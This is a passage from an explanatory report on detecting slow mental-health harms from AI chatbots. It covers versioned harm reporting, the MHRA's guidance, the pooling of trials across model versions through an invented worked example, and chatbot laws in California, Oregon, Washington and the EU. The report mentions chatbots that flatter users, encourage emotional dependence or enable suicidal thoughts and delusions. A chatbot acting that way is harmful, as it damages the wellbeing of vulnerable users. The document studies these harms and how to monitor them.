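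The method works much less well for slow harms. Suppose a year of heavy use doubles someone's risk of depression, and the risk stays doubled for the next year even though the person has stopped. Comparing the two years gives a ratio of 1, because the risk is doubled in both. Adding the years before the person first used a chatbot would help, but the person was younger then, and age also affects the risk of depression. Depression also often has no clear starting date. The method is therefore a good way to test whether a new version triggers mania within weeks, but not whether five years of companionship makes people depressed.

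### Recording versions like vaccine batches

Manufacturers use living cells or organisms to make biological medicines such as vaccines, insulin and antibody treatments. Small changes in production can change the product while its name stays the same. In 1998 the maker of Eprex, a treatment for anaemia, changed a stabilising ingredient in the version it sold outside the United States. Over the next few years, a growing number of patients developed antibodies that stopped their bodies from making red blood cells. Reports that named only the active substance would not have distinguished Eprex from similar products that had not changed. Regulators therefore ask people who report a problem with a biological medicine to give the brand and batch number.

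Reports of AI harm rarely specify which model the person used. The Human Line form for relatives and friends had questions about the platform and when the harm happened, but not about the model. Moore and colleagues had complete conversations and still couldn't determine the model for nine of their 19 participants. Most of the conversations whose model they could identify were with GPT-4o, and they had too little data to compare it with GPT-5.

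An equivalent of the batch record would start with the details that a cohort study should log for each session, such as the date, plan and settings. It would add:

- an exact version code, with separate parts for the model's weights, system prompt and safeguards;
- any point at which the product switched to another model during the conversation;
- roughly how much the chatbot's memory held;
- any company experiment that included the account.

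Few users could supply this, and a grieving parent couldn't. Companies could attach a short code to every conversation and include it when someone exports a chat. A register, held by the company or preferably by a regulator, would record what each code meant. The code would have to identify the product the person used, because consumer apps differ from the developer services that most evaluators test. The research group Transluce, which tested 77 model variants with simulated users in crisis, needed special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to study those differences.

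A register should also give the amount of use for each version, so that reviewers can compare rates of reports. Suppose version A has 30 reports of delusions over 300 million user-months and version B has 20 over 50 million. Version B has fewer reports but four times the rate, at 0.4 per million user-months compared with 0.1 for version A. Publicity could still explain the difference, but reviewers would know which version to examine first.

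Moore and colleagues recommend that companies share anonymised data on harms with independent researchers and public health authorities, including borderline cases in which use looked worrying but nobody reported harm. These cases would be especially useful for studying slow harms, because reviewers could later check what happened to the people involved.

### The UK regulator's work

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has started to extend this kind of monitoring to digital mental health tools, including therapy apps, AI assessments and virtual reality treatments. Stronger rules on monitoring medical devices after release took effect in Great Britain on 16 June 2025. MHRA's *Report on Adverse Event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies (DMHTs)* (2025) describes how the agency then added examples of serious incidents to its guidance for manufacturers.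 An adverse event is any harmful event during treatment, whether or not the treatment caused it.

Examples of harm include a therapy chatbot that enables suicidal thoughts or delusions, an AI assessment that leads to a wrong diagnosis, and a fault in a virtual reality system that makes a patient disoriented or anxious. These examples came from a project whose working group met in April 2025, with input from clinicians, researchers, health service officials and people with experience of mental illness.

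The agency was responding to a gap in how trials report harm. It cites a 2023 review in which only 26% of trials of digital mental health tools reported adverse events in their main results. If most trials don't mention harms, pooling their results will make the tools look safer than they are.

The MHRA also runs the Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and professionals can report suspected problems with medicines and devices. The MHRA and NICE, which advises the health service on treatments, commissioned research on how people identify and report harms from digital mental health tools, and whether they know about Yellow Card. The MHRA published the results as *Digital mental health technology* (2025).

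This work has two main limitations for slow harms from everyday AI use. First, the duty to report applies only to software that counts as a medical device, which depends largely on what the manufacturer says it is for. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT will usually fall outside it, even if millions of people use it for emotional support. Second, the published examples are mostly failures that someone could notice at the time. It would help to add an example of gradual harm, such as a patient who stops seeing friends over six months of using a therapy chatbot.

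### Where the comparison with medicines breaks down

Drug safety monitoring is a good model for finding rare, dramatic harms that nobody predicted. An AI regulator could copy much of it, including a single reporting form, routine screening, expert review and a version code on every report, but the later steps are harder to copy.

Ten years of reports about a medicine can be counted together because the substance doesn't change. But a version of a chatbot may last ten weeks, and its replies also depend on what the user writes and on its stored memory. Splitting the reports by version leaves few for each, while combining them assumes that the versions do similar harm. The best compromise is probably to screen by trait as well as by version, for example by checking whether reports of delusions are more common across versions that score high on flattery.

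Prescription records show who received a drug, at what dose and when, and researchers can often link them to hospital records. AI companies have the usage data and health services have the diagnoses, but hardly anyone has both for the same people. Until that changes, the best substitute is large cohort studies in which participants share their session logs and allow researchers to use their health records. A few countries could also add questions about AI to routine psychiatric assessments.

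Comparisons are difficult even with perfect records. Most people don't take a given medicine, so researchers can usually find similar patients who didn't take it. But more than a billion people use ChatGPT every week, so non-users are becoming scarce and unusual. Researchers can still compare products, versions and amounts of use, but these comparisons wouldn't reveal a harm that every chatbot causes even with modest use.

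The lack of trials before release may be the most serious difference. Trials have usually measured a medicine's common short-term effects before it reaches the market, so voluntary reports are needed mainly to find the rare ones. AI companies test a model's replies before release, but any trials of its effects on people's lives have come afterwards. Voluntary reports would therefore also be needed to find the common harms, including loneliness and depression, which they are worst at detecting.

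## Combining results across models and deciding when to act

A regulator who decides in December 2026 whether to restrict companion features will be making rules for models that come out in 2027, which nobody has studied yet. The best guide to those models is how earlier versions affected people and how much the effects differed between versions.

### Pooling trials of different versions

Researchers could average all the trials as if they had tested one product, but this ignores real differences between versions. They could also treat every trial separately, but then each result stays noisy and none of them applies to the next version. A hierarchical model is a compromise that treats the versions as different but related:

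effect of a version = overall mean + (slope × its behaviour-profile score) + its own deviation

If researchers measure each version's score relative to the average version, the overall mean is the effect of a typical version. The slope is how much the effect changes with each extra point of a trait such as warmth. The deviation is the part of a version's effect that its profile doesn't explain.

In a made-up example without the profile term, five trials each compared one model version with no AI use for four weeks and measured loneliness in standard deviations. Each estimate had a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 0.04, which required about 1,250 people per group.

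| Version | Trial estimate | Distance from mean | Squared distance | Estimate after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | −0.06 | 0.0036 | 0.068 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.084 |
| C | 0.06 | −0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.076 |
| D | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.0036 | 0.092 |
| E | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0.080 |

1. The mean is 0.40 ÷ 5 = 0.08.
2. The squared distances add up to 0.0080. Dividing by 4, one less than the number of trials, gives a variance of 0.0020.
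3. Chance alone would produce a variance of about 0.04² = 0.0016. The remaining 0.0004 is the estimated between-version variation, which is a standard deviation of 0.02.
4. The standard error of the mean is √(0.0020 ÷ 5) = 0.02, so its 95% confidence interval is 0.08 ± 1.96 × 0.02, or about 0.04 to 0.12.
5. The effect of the next version is less certain, because it will have its own deviation from the mean. Combining the two sources of uncertainty gives √(0.02² + 0.02²) ≈ 0.028. Five trials also give only a rough idea of how much versions differ, so a common method multiplies by 3.18 instead of 1.96. The result is a prediction interval of about −0.01 to 0.17.

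The last column of the table shows the individual results after pooling. Most of the spread between versions looks like chance, so pooling keeps only a fifth of each version's distance from the mean (0.0004 ÷ 0.0020). Version D looked seven times as harmful as version A in the trials, but after pooling it looks only about a third worse. A company that withdrew D and kept A would be responding mostly to chance differences.

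### Predicting the next version

The first interval, 0.04 to 0.12, is for the average effect across versions, so it does not on its own show that every version makes people lonelier. A regulator's rule will apply to particular new versions, and the next one might have almost no effect, or twice the average.

Although the prediction interval includes zero, the next version has about a 97% chance of making people lonelier and about a one in four chance of having an effect above 0.10, if the statistical model's assumptions hold. If the regulator thinks only effects above 0.10 justify a restriction, testing each new version would make more sense than restricting or clearing them all.

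Trials of 20 versions with the same spread would narrow the confidence interval to about 0.06 to 0.10, but the prediction interval would still be about 0.03 to 0.13, because more trials can't reduce the real differences between versions. Five trials also give a poor estimate of those differences. The data in the example are compatible with a between-version standard deviation anywhere from zero to about 0.12. If it were 0.12, the next effect could plausibly fall anywhere between −0.18 and 0.34.

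All of this assumes that the next version resembles the ones already tested. The prediction interval would be of little use if, for example, versions A to E were text chatbots that waited for the user to write, and the next one spoke, remembered years of conversation and called users who had gone quiet.

The profile term helps when the new version has more or less of a familiar trait. If each extra point of relationship-seeking adds 0.04, and the new version scores two points above the average of the first five, the prediction becomes 0.08 + 2 × 0.04 = 0.16. Five trials are too few to estimate that slope well (a common rule of thumb is ten per trait), so the estimate should come from trials that randomise the trait within one model, as Kirk and colleagues did. If the new version has a feature that none of the earlier versions had, the regulator needs a new trial, because no slope can account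 for that feature.

Researchers should also pool only trials that address the same question over about the same length of time. A prediction from the pooled results applies only to that length of time.

### When different designs disagree

Repeating a study reduces chance error but not bias, so pooling twenty cohort studies with the same confounding will give an estimate that is very precise but wrong.

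Triangulation means comparing study designs that are likely to be wrong in different ways. If a cohort study that probably exaggerates harm and a trial that probably understates it both find harm, no single bias can easily explain the agreement. If they disagree, the true effect may lie between the two estimates. Before they see the results, researchers should write down which way they expect each design to err, because afterwards they can easily explain away whichever finding they dislike.

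For loneliness, the evidence so far points in partly different directions.

| Design | Finding | Which way it could err |
|---|---|---|
| Cohort (Folk and Dunn) | Social chatbot use predicted later isolation on one of two measures | Towards harm, if unmeasured distress drives both |
| Deactivation trial (Zhao and colleagues) | Two weeks without AI made people slightly less lonely | Towards harm, if people expected to feel better; away from it, if the harm doesn't reverse in two weeks |
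| Chatbot trials (Fang and colleagues; Guingrich and Graziano) | No significant effect of chatbot type, and no significant difference from word games | Away from harm, because doses were low and the trials were short |

The cohort and the deactivation trial agree, but both could overstate harm, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. The null results don't offset that support, because Fang and colleagues' study had no group without a chatbot, and Guingrich and Graziano's trial was too small to reliably detect an effect of 0.10. The most likely explanation is probably that ordinary AI use makes people slightly lonelier, but the evidence is thin. A deactivation trial that logged participants' calls and messages to friends would help, because participants' expectations should affect logs less than questionnaire answers.

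Social media research has the same split, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that its literature reviews tend to favor the results of the trials. Reviewers of AI research could easily do the same.

### The case for acting on less evidence

Even with better methods, good evidence on slow harms will take years. Orben and Matias (2025), in *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, argue that the way science and policy currently work together makes the delay worse. The University of Cambridge summary of their argument describes a cycle:

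1. Companies release products to millions of people and look for harms afterwards. They spend too little on safety research, which leaves the job to independent scientists.
2. Those scientists lack money and access to company data, so they can't produce strong causal evidence in time.
3. Without that evidence, governments struggle to regulate.
4. Companies that face little regulation have even less reason to pay for safety research.

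Matias adds that some executives have allegedly refused to fund safety research without causal evidence of harm, which they also declined to fund.

Orben (2025), in *The fight to keep big tech in check*, describes how funders pay for studies only once public concern is high, and by then politicians want answers quickly. TikTok reached 17.7 million monthly users in Britain, 26% of the population, within two years of its launch there, which is less time than a good long-term study takes.

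Their main proposal, "minimum viable evidence", is that policymakers and researchers should need less evidence to start testing ways to reduce a possible harm when there is too little safety information about a product and no way to produce it quickly. Panels of affected people, members of the public or "science courts" (expert groups that make rapid assessments) could set the threshold. It would fall further if a company obstructed independent research and kept its own safety tests secret, which would give companies a reason to share data.

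Research on harms and tests of remedies would then run in parallel. For example, a company could make a less flattering chatbot the default for a random half of its users while cohort studies continue. If those users became less lonely than the rest, the company would have found a remedy and evidence that flattery was part of the cause.

Orben and Matias also want public registries where people can report harms, as they already can with polluted waterways. Existing records, such as those on deaths or domestic violence, could note whether AI was involved. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* explains a related idea, a public list of unconfirmed harms. Items would move up, down or off the list as evidence came in, so that researchers could decide what to study and companies could start on solutions early.

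The parallel approach is the strongest part of the argument, although it can't make slow harms appear any faster. If friendships take two years to fade, testing a remedy will also take about two years, but some people get the protection in the meantime. The registries and the list are less suited to slow harms. Consumer Reports expects the list to start from severe incidents, so delusions would probably rank far above loneliness, which signal screening tends to miss for the same reasons.

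### The cost of acting too soon

Some researchers fear that AI is becoming the subject of the next moral panic (a wave of alarm out of proportion to the evidence), and that lower standards of evidence would encourage it. Publicity is a poor guide to the quality of research. When Mansfield and colleagues collected 25 of the most publicised reviews on young people's technology use and mental health, they replaced two because of concerns about research integrity.

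Restricting chatbots can also do harm, because they comfort some lonely people and help others learn. According to a summary of work by Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, overly restrictive policies could reduce these benefits, but inaction may allow harm to continue. The summary recommends rules that adapt to new findings.

One reply is that minimum viable evidence lowers the threshold for testing a remedy, not for banning a product. It is consistent to doubt that a harm is large and still want to test protections against it. Orben herself recalls telling worried parents that the evidence doesn't show social media to be the main cause of the decline in children's mental health.

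In testimony about young people, the psychologist Mitch Prinstein told the US Senate that "we don't need to wait for long-term studies to act", because decades of research on child development already provide a basis for action (Prinstein, 2025). This is a good argument for protections with little downside, but research on human friendships can't show how large a chatbot's effect is.

The amount of evidence a regulator needs should depend on the measure it plans to take. Suppose the measure costs C if the chatbot is harmless and brings a net benefit of B if it is harmful. Acting is then better on average when the probability of harm exceeds C ÷ (B + C). The figures below are invented.

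| Measure | Cost if harmless | Net benefit if harmful | Act if the probability of harm is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less flattery by default | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Ban for under-18s | 30 | 20 | 60% |

A regulator who thought harm was 40% likely would change the default but not impose the ban. Haidt's claim that children lose little if social media is wrongly restricted is in effect a claim that C is small. That claim is harder to defend for chatbots that also help with homework. People will disagree about these numbers, but if they write them down, they can at least see whether they disagree about the evidence or about the value of what a rule would take away.

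JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the Virginia legislature's technology commission, considers the same risks and favors legislation. It draws three lessons from social media: voluntary commitments by companies mostly failed, scientific evidence alone didn't produce timely policy, and a lack of public data delayed action. It also recommends reviewing a new law's data after one year. That is long enough to find out whether companies are reporting properly, but probably too short to tell whether fewer people have become lonely.

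### Who has to monitor what

California was among the first states to regulate companion chatbots. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators to have a protocol for conversations about suicide and to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. From 1 July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services and what protocols they have for handling suicidal thoughts.

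The law allows the report to contain only that information, so it can't cover loneliness, dependence or loss of skill. It won't be much use for measuring suicide risk either, because the number of referrals rises when more users are in crisis, but also when the company gains users or gets better at detecting distress. The report won't include the number of users or the model version.

An earlier draft of the law would have required regular audits by an independent third party and a count of how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. Neither requirement is in the final law. JCOTS reports that many advocacy groups withdrew their support after changes that industry had asked for.

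Sixteen states passed chatbot laws in the first seven months of 2026, and several modelled theirs on California's (JCOTS). The laws in Oregon and Washington take effect on 1 January 2027 (Mayer Brown, *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws*, 2026). Oregon requires annual filings (Orrick, *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, 2026), and Washington requires annual public reporting on safeguards and help for users in crisis (BakerHostetler).

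Some of the new laws do address a slow harm. MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* explains that Oregon's law requires operators to prevent chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors, and MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that limits on emotional dependency for minors are common. But these rules cover how a chatbot behaves, so an operator could follow them without checking whether its teenage users are becoming more dependent.

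The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents. Serious incidents include deaths and serious harm to someone's health, so a suicide could qualify, but a gradual loss of friends involves no obvious incident to report. The Act's broader duty to monitor a product throughout its life applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, and an ordinary chatbot used for companionship usually falls outside that group.

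| Law | What companies must monitor or report | Does it cover slow harms? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Crisis referrals and suicide protocols, every year from July 2027 | No |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Annual filings from 2027 | Limits simulated dependence with minors, but this is not a duty to measure it |
| Washington HB 2225 | Annual public reports from 2027 on safeguards and crisis help | Mostly no, although operators must have protocols for detecting eating disorders |
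| EU AI Act | Systemic risks and serious incidents, for the most powerful models | Possibly in risk assessments; rarely in incident reports |
| EU Digital Services Act | Systemic risks, including to mental wellbeing, for ChatGPT from January 2027 | Yes in principle, if it covers ordinary chat as well as search |

Two American proposals would do more. A Virginia bill would have required operators to identify users who were becoming emotionally dependent and to reduce the risk, but the legislature sent it for study. The SAFE BOTs Act, a federal bill that had only been introduced as of August 2026, would order a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health. It would also stop states from passing their own laws on the same matters. The four-year study would mainly address the access question, because it would span many model versions.

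The new state laws could also serve as natural experiments. Researchers could compare teenagers in Oregon with teenagers in a state without such a law, before and after 1 January, but they have less than four weeks left to collect the "before" data. The comparison may not last, either. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* (2026) suggests that inconsistent state laws may push companies to apply the strictest standard everywhere. Teenagers in the comparison state would then get the same protections, and the study would find no difference even if the protections worked.

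### Who is setting the research agenda

In January 2026, about 30 experts met online for a workshop that Delft University of Technology organised with support from the World Health Organization. According to WHO's *Towards responsible AI for mental health and well-being* (2026), they recommended treating generative AI use as a public mental health concern, including when the tools were not designed for mental health. They also wanted people with experience of mental illness to help design mental health support tools.

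Their remaining recommendation, the one most relevant to slow harms, is that assessments and monitoring of AI should cover its effects on mental health. The organisers' account, Mondai's *Towards Responsible AI for Mental Health & Well-being* (2026), names three kinds of measure: influences on health such as social connectedness, short-term measures such as depressive symptoms, and long-term ones such as emotional dependence. This is broader than anything in the state reports, but the labels could mislead about timing, because dependence can start within weeks while social connectedness may take years to change. Monitors should therefore follow all three for as long as they can. The recommendations don't bind any company or government.

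A larger effort began in February 2026, when the researcher Zak Stein launched what is now the AI Psychological Research Coalition. Its first conference, at the University of North Carolina in October, brought together psychologists, lawyers, parents and advocacy groups (Chatterjee, 2026, *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health*). The coalition announced the results in *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026).

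SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) lists seven areas the participants agreed to prioritise, among them relationships, dependence, thinking skills and child development. They also planned shared research infrastructure and a literature review that they would keep updating. Both would help researchers study slow harms, since teams could share outcome measures and a table of model versions. The Center for Humane Technology, one of the coalition's partners, says a shortage of chat logs is preventing clinicians from studying effects over weeks and months.

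Several of the coalition's partners are campaigning organisations. Fairplay (2026), which joined at the launch, lobbies for laws to protect children from AI and had backed a model chatbot bill a month earlier. The coalition was originally called the AI Psychological *Harms* Research Coalition, and SmarterArticles quotes its literature review as "a joint effort to bridge research and advocacy". The coalition also collects stories from adults who noticed significant changes in behaviour, mood or relationships after long use of AI. As with other voluntary reports, researchers can use these stories to decide what to study, but not to estimate how common a harm is.

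The coalition already describes AI as harmful, so it will find it awkward to publish a result that shows no harm. This doesn't make its research wrong, and companies that study their own chatbots have a conflict of interest too. The coalition could make its findings more convincing by registering its analyses in advance, committing to publish null results, and inviting researchers who doubt the harm to help design the studies.
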